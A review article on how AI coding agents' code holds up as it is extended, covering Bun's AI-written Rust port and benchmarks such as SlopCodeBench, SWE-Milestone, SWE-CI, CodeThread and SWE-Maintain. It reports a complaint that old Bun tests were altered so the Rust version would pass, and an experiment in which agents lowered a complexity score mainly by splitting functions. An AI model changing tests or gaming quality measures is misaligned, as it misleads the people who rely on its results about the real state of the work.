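Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could test the new version as well as the old. Willison (2026) considers this crucial to the project. On Linux, the suite contains more than 60,000 tests, which make about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. heise online's *AI Porting* records a complaint that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement doesn't rule this out.

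The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an agent set a storage size to 64, where the original used 2,048. That cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A comment beside the number marked it as temporary, so someone reading the file could have caught the mistake that the tests missed.

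Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig and a harsh critic of Bun, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the same test suite missed many bugs in the old code. He asks why anyone should trust it to catch the bugs in a million new lines. That's a fair objection to relying on the tests alone. Sumner's case for the new version also rests on Rust's compiler, which rejects many kinds of memory error that Zig allows, and he reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs.

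Rust's compiler makes fewer of these checks in code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which made up about 4% of the new Bun in July. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system produced a week after the merge, found that some functions were wrongly marked as safe. This is worse than untidy code because programmers rely on the label when they call a function. The audit estimated that the team could make about 9,300 unsafe places safe, while about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe.

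Opinions differ on whether people understand the result. Liu (2026), an outside developer, argues that no person has read all of the code, because Claude both wrote and reviewed it. Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching errors and read much of the code himself, side by side with the original. He says anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one.

Sumner's claim is plausible for his own team, but it is less reassuring for a newcomer who never knew the Zig version. The resemblance can also mislead programmers who know the old code well. According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line both carried out a step and checked its result. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the step never happened and part of Bun's development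 server stopped working.

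## How structure worsens when agents keep extending their own code

Near the end of Anthropic's compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones. A single project can't show how common that is, and neither can most benchmarks, because their tasks end before anyone has to build on the agent's work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by having them repeatedly extend their own programs.

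### Living with early choices

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, and there are 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a written specification of what the program should do. At each later checkpoint, it gets new requirements and the folder as it left it, but not its earlier conversation.

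The specifications describe only external behaviour, such as the commands a user can type and the format of the output. They don't name any functions or prescribe a design, so the agent has to choose the structure. It sees a few examples of correct output but none of the tests. In the main experiment, the instructions were only to write a program that fully met the specification and to list the software it depended on. They didn't mention code quality.

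One of the problems, `code_search`, is a tool for searching a folder of source code:

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find exact text or regular expressions in Python files |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Find code by its structure, so that `print($X)` matches any call to `print` with one argument |
| 4 | Add rules that select parts of the code, and correct matches automatically |
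| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files too |

At the first two checkpoints, the program can treat every file as plain text. At the third, it has to work out the grammar of each file, so an agent that built everything around text search may have to rewrite most of its program.

An early shortcut can also become a problem as the list of languages grows. Suppose an agent writes separate code for every combination of rule type and language. It needs 2 pieces of code at the first checkpoint, 6 at the second, 9 at the third, 12 at the fourth and 24 at the last. An agent that writes one piece for each rule type and one for each language needs only 10 at the end. This is an extreme case, since text search works the same way in every language, but separate pieces look reasonable when there are only two.

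By the last checkpoint, one solution had most of its decisions in a single 117-line function that handled every type of rule inside one loop.

### How the benchmark measures structure

Orlanski and colleagues wanted a measure that rises when an agent keeps adding logic to functions that are already complicated. They first give each function a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of lines of source code (SLOC):

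mass = CC × √SLOC

A function's mass grows with the square root of its line count, so quadrupling the lines at the same complexity only doubles the mass. Complexity therefore counts for more than length. Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, McCabe's limit.

Suppose the shop's program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
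|---|---|---|---|
| Price an order | 24 | 100 | 24 × 10 = 240 |
| Read an address | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Print a label | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only the pricing function is above the limit, so erosion is 240 / 280, or about 0.86.

Suppose a programmer splits the pricing function into four functions, each with a complexity of 7 and 25 lines. None has a complexity above 10, so erosion falls to 0. But the program makes about as many decisions as before, because the original function, with a complexity of 24, contained 23 conditions and the four new ones contain 24 in total. Splitting it into two functions, with complexities of 12 and 13 and 50 lines each, would have barely lowered erosion, to 0.82, because both would still be above 10.

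Erosion is 0 whether or not the split improves the code. If the four functions calculate the postage, the tax, the discount and the total, a reader can check each one separately. But if somebody cut the original every 25 lines, the reader has to jump between four places to follow one calculation.

The benchmark's other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated. A program looks for 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as this needless check:

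```python
if not parcels:
    return total
for parcel in parcels:
    total += postage(parcel.kg)
return total
```

The first two lines are unnecessary, because a loop over an empty list does nothing anyway. A line also counts towards verbosity if its block has the same structure as another, even when the names differ.

### What happened as the programs grew

None of the 15 models completed any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT-5.5, met the strict standard at 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196), meaning its program passed every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones.

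This standard is harsh because a single mistake at the second checkpoint can make every later one fail, even if the agent does everything else correctly. A perfect result is also unlikely on a large test suite, since small chances of failure add up over many tests. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for new requirements, GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% of checkpoints. On the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 67.3%.

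Erosion rose between the start and end of a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average program had 3.6 highly complex functions at the start and 23.7 at the end. Some increase is natural in a growing program, but the average complexity of each program's most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

The clearest example comes from `forge`, a tool for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's version grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first the agent used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. Later it replaced this with its own loop, which repeated the same two branches for seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. One short helper function could have handled them all.

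Each new pair was a small, safe change that didn't touch the working options. Copying a shared function has the same advantage when an agent is rewarded for passing every test. Copying also explains most of the rise in verbosity. Duplicated structure grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of the wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

### Are people any better?

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks:

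| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' programs, all checkpoints | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Human projects, latest version | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. One was Hugging Face's transformers library, which keeps a separate, largely repetitive set of files for each family of AI models. A high verbosity score can therefore reflect a deliberate choice.

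These programs are small and new, while many of the human projects are large and mature. This matters for the comparison because size affects a measure based on shares. If the shop's program kept its pricing function but had ten times as many small functions, its erosion would fall from 0.86 to 240 / 640, or about 0.38, even though the pricing function would be just as hard to read.

But erosion usually rises as the agents' programs grow, whereas it should tend to fall if size explained the difference. The human projects also score similarly regardless of popularity, averaging 0.33 for those with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub and 0.37 for those with more than 10,000. This is weaker evidence because stars are only a rough guide to size, but it doesn't suggest that small projects score like agents.

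The comparison of speed is less convincing. Erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint in the agents' programs and by a median of 0.005 per step in the human projects, about a fifth as fast. But a checkpoint always adds a substantial set of features, while a step in the human data runs from one randomly chosen change to the next, with up to 30 changes sampled from a project's whole history, so it might contain a trivial edit or a year of work. It is safer to compare how often erosion rose, which was in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects.

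The agents also had less reason to keep their code well structured. People who maintain a project for years expect to keep working with their own code, while the agents were told they only needed to solve the specification. A fairer test would give human programmers the same specifications, one at a time, with the same instructions. Without that test, the results are good evidence that agents left to themselves concentrate complexity as they work, but only moderate evidence that people in the same position would do much better.

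### Asking for better code

Instructions made a large difference to the level of erosion. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternative prompts on three GPT models. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid oversized functions, long chains of conditions, needless checks and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. It also repeated much of the anti-slop prompt's style advice.

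| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
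| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower average erosion than the human projects. These models could therefore write less eroded code than they did under the basic instructions, which did not require it. However, the prompt nearly describes the two measures, since its ban on oversized functions targets erosion and its ban on single-use variables targets verbosity. Some of the gain may be limited to the habits the prompt listed.

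The prompts helped the agents start with cleaner code but did much less to stop the decline. On average, the measures still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended its problems with better scores than it started with.

The cleaner code also passed fewer tests. The strict solve rate fell in five of the six trials and stayed the same in the other. The prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average. Each rate comes from a single run, so GPT-5.4's loss of two or three checkpoints could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's fall from 29 checkpoints to 18 or 16 is less likely to be. One possible reason is that reorganising working code gives the agent more chances to break it. A weaker model, MiniMax M2.7, solved five checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt and four without it, too few to support a conclusion.

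Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared techniques for improving generated code and found that instructions about quality increased the number of issues that automatic code checkers reported when a model had a single call to write a program. Complexity hardly changed. Similar advice helped the agents in SlopCodeBench more, perhaps because they had many steps in which to read and revise their programs.

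### Newer models

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had noticeably lower erosion than the other 13 models in the paper, which scored between 0.64 and 0.76 with the basic prompt. That looked like the start of an improvement, but later models haven't followed it consistently. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page had these results in late November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved (strict) |
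|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 0.66 | 0.38 | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.75 | 0.36 | 13.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 13.3% |

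Verbosity has improved more clearly than erosion. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting writes less verbose code than the average human project, but more than half of its programs' complexity is still in functions above the limit. The strict solve rate has barely risen, with the best result going from 29 checkpoints to 32, even though these models are far more capable than GPT-5.5 at most other work.

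Effort seems to matter as much as the model does. With the same version of the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50 when it could think for longer. The higher-effort setting cost about four times as much per checkpoint ($4.17 instead of $0.99) and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. A team that chose the cheaper setting because its code passes tests about as often would get more tangled code.

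The leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether newer models' programs degrade more slowly between checkpoints. Results on other measures are somewhat more encouraging. Kadam found that maintainability rose with capability across 13 current models.

### Getting under the limit

Agents can lower their erosion score by splitting functions, as in the shop example, and an experiment shows that they do. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had the harness measure an agent's code after every change. If a changed function had a complexity above 6, the harness flagged it and prompted the agent to simplify it. For comparison, other agents got the same general instructions but no measurements.

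On SlopCodeBench, the measurements almost eliminated erosion. Average erosion in GPT-6 Luna's final programs was 0.70 without them and less than 0.01 with them. Chapados and colleagues then checked how much of the change came from splitting code into more functions. In both sets of programs, they merged functions called from only one place back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained.

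Most of the improvement therefore depended on how the agents had divided their code into functions, but some of it was substantive, because the same three models' programs also had 14% to 21% less branching in total. The feedback had no detectable effect on any model's test results.

Erosion is still useful when agents aren't trying to lower it. In the original experiment, nobody told the agents about the measure, so they had no reason to split functions just to satisfy it, and a high score meant that a few functions held most of the complexity. Once an agent works towards the score, a low value is much weaker evidence of good structure. Kadam's review of 628 studies found the same problem with other automatic measures of quality. For example, some fixes satisfied a code checker but not human reviewers.

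### Does erosion predict trouble?

Another objection is that a static measure, which is calculated without running the code, may have little to do with how hard the code is to work on. Orlanski's early post *slop code bench* explained that "slop" wasn't a judgment of overall code quality. It also reported preliminary signs that progress slowed as erosion built up.

The later paper gives that idea little support. Orlanski and colleagues compared each program's measurements with the agent's results at the next checkpoint. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

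| Measure of the current program | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will go well, and the number of lines of code is a better predictor. The choice of threshold doesn't explain this. Orlanski and colleagues tried thresholds of 8, 10 and 12, each with three ways of accounting for length, and erosion correlated only weakly with the pass rate in all nine versions.

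Chapados and colleagues suggest two reasons why simpler code might not yet lead to better test results. The programs may be too small for structure to matter much, since a strong model can read a few thousand lines however badly they are structured. Many failures also come from misread specifications and missed special cases, which can occur in simple code too. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is evidence that erosion does harm. The measure is best treated as a description of where the complexity sits, and experiments should test directly whether poor structure makes later work harder.

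### When new features break old ones

Regressions are a more direct sign of trouble because users can notice them. In three 2026 benchmarks that tested agents on long sequences of changes, working features became hard to preserve.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) compared how well agents extended their own code and how well they extended a finished reference version. Most scored 22 to 40 points higher on the reference version, and the agent that did best there came third with its own code. Weaker agents tended to miss early requirements, while the strongest more often failed when they had to correct something or keep old behaviour intact.

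Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real projects instead of new programs in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark they presented at a machine-learning conference under its earlier name, *EvoClaw*. The benchmark divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development that changes about 27 files on average. The agent starts from the human-written code and works through the milestones in dependency order, keeping its own changes from one milestone to the next.

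The score for a milestone combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision measures how many of the changes in test results are improvements:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. Suppose an agent fixes 15 of the new tests and breaks 30 of the old ones, or about half a percent. Its recall is 15/17, or 0.88, its precision is 16/46, or 0.35, and its score is 0.50. If it had broken nothing, it would have scored 0.94.

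When every milestone started from the project's own code, the strongest agents scored over 80%. When agents had to continue from their own work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38.0%. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Total recall kept rising almost steadily through the sequence, so the agents could still add features. But precision levelled off early, which slowed every model's overall progress.

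Deng and colleagues tracked each broken test until the agent repaired it or the sequence ended. One early mistake could make tests fail across dozens of later milestones, and these inherited failures made up a growing share of the problems. Much of the fall from 80% to 38% therefore comes from old mistakes that nobody repaired, so it doesn't mean that agents make twice as many mistakes on their own code. An AI reviewer attributed about 57% of the failures to ordinary errors of logic. Tangled structure may have made those errors more likely or harder to find, but the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of structure from the effect of the errors.

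Within the same family of models, agents that read and searched the code more did better. The agents with the worst results edited the same files repeatedly and rarely ran the tests, so they had little chance to notice what they had broken.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents get through a long job without breaking anything. Each of its 100 tasks covers part of a real Python project's history, on average 233 days and 71 changes. An "architect" agent looks at the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, a "programmer" agent changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

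Most of the 20 models finished fewer than a quarter of their tasks without a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, managed more than half. A small risk in each round can produce figures like these. If a task takes 20 rounds and each round has an independent 6.7% chance of breaking something, about 25% of tasks will finish without a regression (0.933²⁰ ≈ 0.25). Halving the risk per round would raise that to about 50%.

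Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, although for 11 models each regression tended to break a smaller share of the tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents finish the easy requirements first and then rely more on trial and error, making many small changes to the hard parts.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary coding agent, because the rules forbade the programmer agent to run any tests, so it couldn't notice and repair a regression before finishing its round. The models in both SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI also date from early 2026 or before. Chen and colleagues found that newer models from the same company always scored higher, so current models may cause fewer regressions.

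SWE-CI also compared the agents' code with the human developers' code on tasks the agents had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the humans on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which combines several measures, including cyclomatic complexity. The agents changed fewer lines than the humans did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the humans changed the extra lines to improve the structure, while the agents did the minimum to meet each requirement.

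That fits the pattern in SlopCodeBench, where agents kept adding to functions that were already too complex. But SWE-CI instructed the programmer agent to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope of its work, so an agent that added one more condition to a tangled function without restructuring it was following its instructions.

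## Whether agent-written code makes the next change harder

An agent's success rate can fall over a long project because the later tasks are harder. To test whether agent-written code is also a cause, researchers can give an agent the same task on human-written code and on agent-written code. Two groups did this in 2026, and both found that agents did worse on agent-written code, but they disagree about whether this still happens when that code passes its tests.

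### One task, two versions of the code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) splits ordinary benchmark tasks into two steps, using a framework called CodeThread. In the first, the researchers delete the bodies of the functions involved in a task, leaving only their names and inputs, and an agent writes the functions again from a description. This produces two versions of the program, one with the original human functions and one with the agent's. In the second step, the agent gets the benchmark's original bug report or feature request and works on each version separately.

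The agent's version qualifies only if it passes every regression test and fails every test for the requested change, just as the human version does. Otherwise the agent would start the second step with broken code, or with some of the work already done.

The tasks came from four benchmarks and numbered 1,377, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. Four models took part, and each one wrote the first step and then carried out the second. For 406 of the tasks, all four models had a qualifying first step. Adding up the results by type of task gives these totals:

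| Model | Solved on human code (of 406) | Solved on agent code (of 406) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

On average, the agents' solve rate was 5.5 percentage points lower on agent-written code. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks than the other three benchmarks.

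In four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent code did at least as well as the human code. GPT-5 gained 3.1 points on one benchmark and 0.8 on another. Claude gained 6.2 points on FeatBench, a set of feature requests, and MiniMax showed no change there. Only 16 FeatBench tasks qualified for all four models, so Claude's gain comes from one task and GPT-5's 12.5-point loss on the same benchmark comes from two.

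Refactoring tasks had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points, followed by tasks that combined refactoring with new features (6.8), new features alone (6.3), and bug fixes (4.1). I would not rely on this order, because there were only 70 refactoring tasks and the results varied by model. Changes on refactoring tasks ranged from a 15.7-point loss to a 2.9-point gain, and Claude's largest drop was on bug fixes.

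Each model attempted each version only once, and two attempts on identical code can end differently, so chance affects any single comparison. Across all the data, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. The successful version was the human-written one in 64.3% of these cases and the agent-written one in 35.7%. Chance alone would have split them about evenly, so the overall gap is probably real, but many of the individual results must be due to chance.

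### Differences that the tests missed

A difference in behaviour that no test catches can cause trouble at the next change. Suppose the shop's program has these two versions of `billable_kilos`, the function that rounds a parcel's weight up:

```python
# Human version
def billable_kilos(parcel):
    return math.ceil(parcel["kg"])

# Agent's version
def billable_kilos(parcel):
    return math.ceil(parcel.get("kg", 0))
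```

Both versions pass any test in which the parcel has a weight. If the weight is missing, the human's version stops with an error, while the agent's version treats it as zero, and the customer pays only the base charge of 3.

Now the shop wants parcels without a weight to go to a member of staff. In the human-written version, an agent can add code that catches the error and sends the parcel to staff. The same change does nothing in the agent-written version, because the error never occurs.

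Patel and colleagues found real cases like this. In a Go program, the human-written code saved the time of the latest heartbeat, a signal that a component is still running. The agent's code returned early without saving that time, and the follow-up change produced an empty date. In a TypeScript program, the agent added a "disabled" property to a menu option, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box, and all nine tests of the follow-up change failed.

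To see how much such differences matter, they took 405 of the 454 cases and looked for measures that predicted which version would fail. An odds ratio above 1 means that a higher value made it more likely that the agent's version was the one that failed:

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cyclomatic complexity in the agent's functions | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Extra lines in the agent's functions | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
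| Changed input checks or error handling in the agent's functions | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Extra lines in the follow-up change to the agent's version | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |

If the agent's version had a 60% chance of being the one that failed, an odds ratio of 1.83 would raise that chance to about 73%. A language model assigned the labels for changed behaviour. A manual check confirmed 48 of 50 labels, and labels from a second model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

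The last measure is hard to interpret because running into trouble may lead an agent to write more lines. Easier tasks also made it more likely that only the agent's version failed.

Changed behaviour explains only a minority of the failures, though. A language model also examined 262 cases in which only the human version led to success and the agent's functions differed from the human ones in more than style. It traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%). It judged the failure unrelated to the difference in 74.4%, and Patel and colleagues did not establish what caused those failures.

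The experiment is a weak test of whether structure matters, because the agent had little freedom to organise the program badly. It had to keep the original functions' names and inputs, and in the example that Patel and colleagues print, the description even listed the steps to implement. The intervals for complexity and length are also wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

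The behaviour of the human-written code is not always better, either. The original program may have treated a missing weight as an error by accident. But the developers wrote their later tests around that behaviour, so part of the gap may arise because the agent's code behaves differently from the original, rather than because it is faulty.

### Three changes in a row

CodeThread excludes code that doesn't work by design, but agents can leave such code behind in ordinary use. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes it. The paper's benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own.

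SWE-Maintain scores the agents with hidden tests. Before the experiment, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' changes in order and checked that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, apart from a few that the developers deliberately made obsolete with a later change. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code is responsible.

The experiment covered five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. The agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The rate was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap was 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third.

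Both attempts at the first change start from identical code, so any difference between their results is due to chance. That difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction from the later gap, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gap.

The gap grows to 14.0 points if success also requires every earlier test to pass. This table uses that stricter standard and divides the tasks by the state of the code that the agent had left itself:

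| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All earlier tests pass and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code was already failing earlier tests. This is mostly to be expected, since the agents solved about half of the first tasks at best and moved on regardless. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26% it lacked a name or function signature that the tests relied on.

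As in SWE-Milestone, much of the gap therefore comes from old failures that were never repaired. The agents had little reason to repair them, because nobody had asked them to and they couldn't see the failing tests. Running those tests after each change would reveal many of the failures immediately.

Existing failures also made new tasks harder. When the code already failed earlier tests, agents' success rate on new tasks was 7.6 points lower than on the developers' code. The gap was still 4.4 points when the code gave wrong results but had no missing names or signatures.

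In one example, an agent worked on unidiff, a library that reads descriptions of code changes. Its first task was to add a function that accepts such a description as a string. The agent split the string into lines but lost the characters that mark where each line ends, so its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. The agent did this correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it found the faulty line-splitting code and copied it.

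When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage of building on it disappeared. Among the 619 such cases in which the next task still had to be done, agents succeeded 2.7 percentage points more often on their own code than on the developers' code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code makes the next change harder mainly because of the failures it passes on, and that code without such failures is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

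That conclusion is a little too strong, because a small disadvantage is still possible. The +2.7 figure uses the stricter standard. On the new task alone, the agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better.

Pan and colleagues also measured six properties of the agent's earlier changes that might explain why they helped or hurt in individual cases, including the size of the change and the complexity of the changed code. None of the six predicted harm, but only 36 cases showed harm, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The agent's own code was more likely to be an advantage when the changed code was simpler than the developers' version, which is some sign that structure affects whether earlier changes help.

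### Why the results differ

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both suggest that changed behaviour causes more trouble for the next agent than untidy code does. For code that passes its tests, however, CodeThread still reports a gap of 5.5 points, while SWE-Maintain reports roughly none.

The most likely explanation is that "passes its tests" means different things in the two experiments. In SWE-Maintain, the tests check the behaviour the agent has just added, and reviewers confirmed that each test matches a stated requirement. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites existing functions, and the project's existing tests check them. Those tests may cover the functions only lightly, as in the example where every test parcel has a weight, so they could miss more differences in behaviour.

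Even in SWE-Maintain, two solutions that pass the same tests can differ in ways that affect later changes. In parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, an agent had to make the program work with Python 3. The developers defined the missing name `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the code that the task used. Both solutions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version.

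This example shows how a narrow repair can cause trouble later. It also shows how the comparison can favour the developers, because the people who wrote the later code knew `xrange` was available. An agent that had rewritten the whole file to use the modern name would have had the same problem.

Task size probably matters too. The developers' changes in SWE-Maintain typically alter 17 lines in one file, while follow-up tasks from SWE-bench Pro change about five files and eleven functions on average. CodeThread's average gap was 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro but 3.8 on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are much closer in size to SWE-Maintain's. A 3.8-point gap is at the edge of SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task alone, so the two results may not conflict for small changes.

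CodeThread tested four older models, and one of them, GPT-5, showed no overall gap. SWE-Maintain tested newer but inexpensive models. Neither experiment tested the strongest current agents, which may preserve behaviour better.

The way CodeThread selects tasks may widen the gap it reports. It excludes an agent's functions if they already pass any test for the follow-up change. Some of those functions may have been better than the human originals, and including them would have improved the agents' results. In SWE-Maintain, only ten of the 647 next tasks were already solved, and including them makes almost no difference.

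Both experiments ran each attempt once, but only SWE-Maintain has a direct check on chance, which comes from the first change in each sequence. Both might also favour human code because models may have seen the original projects during training. Pan and colleagues point out that this advantage should also have appeared where the agents' code passed all the earlier tests, but it did not.

The evidence suggests that a good test suite removes most of the handicap of agent-written code on small changes, but a handicap of several points is plausible on larger ones. Neither experiment provides much evidence about structure that worsens over dozens of changes. SWE-Maintain stops after three changes, and half of its projects have fewer than 1,750 lines of Python, which may be too few for structure to matter much.

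### When people make the next change

Poor structure might slow people down more than agents, because people can't read thousands of lines as quickly. The best experiment on this question predates autonomous agents. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) recruited 151 participants in late 2024, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, producing 76 solutions, about half of them written with AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

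The people who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who extended code written without AI. The times varied so much that the true difference could be anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. Code quality scores after the second phase were almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a scale of 1 to 10, and so was test coverage.

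The two groups differed more in the details than in the averages. Of the participants who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function more complex, compared with 31% of the others. Often they added another branch to a search function that already had several. But they were also more likely to remove such complexity (20% against 9%). They seem to have had more opportunities to do both in the AI-assisted code.

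Borg and colleagues planned for 128 participants in the second phase but got 75. With 75, they would miss a medium-sized effect about four times in ten and a small one most of the time, so the experiment rules out a very large penalty but not a modest one.

Two-thirds of the people assigned to the second phase also never submitted a working solution. If some of them gave up because the code was hard to follow, the completion times would not reflect that, since they cover only people who finished. However, random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, and many volunteers drop out for reasons unrelated to the code.

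The larger limitation is that a programmer worked on every AI-assisted solution. Some programmers let the assistant do most of the work, but Borg and colleagues saw no case of anyone handing the entire task to an autonomous agent. One participant with 30 years' experience described constantly prompting the assistant for better code and spotting its poor suggestions. The second group therefore inherited code that a programmer had usually guided and at least partly read.

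An experiment with current agents could use the same design but have an agent do the first task alone. Patel and colleagues considered having people make the follow-up changes in CodeThread but decided it was impractical to recruit enough developers.

### What happens to merged pull requests

Records from real projects cover far more changes than any experiment. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) examined 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents and 5,044 by people from popular open-source projects to see how often somebody had to fix a change within 30 days of the merge.

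Researchers first looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one file the agent had changed, and found them for 22.9% of the agents' changes. They then had a language model check whether each later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced, and compared a sample of its answers with human judgements. Only 4.5% of the agents' changes had a confirmed fix. Most later fixes to the same files addressed other problems, which is a good reason to distrust studies that only count later edits.

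Over the same period, 3.68% of the agents' changes and 2.34% of the human ones had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is small, about 13 extra fixes per thousand merged changes.

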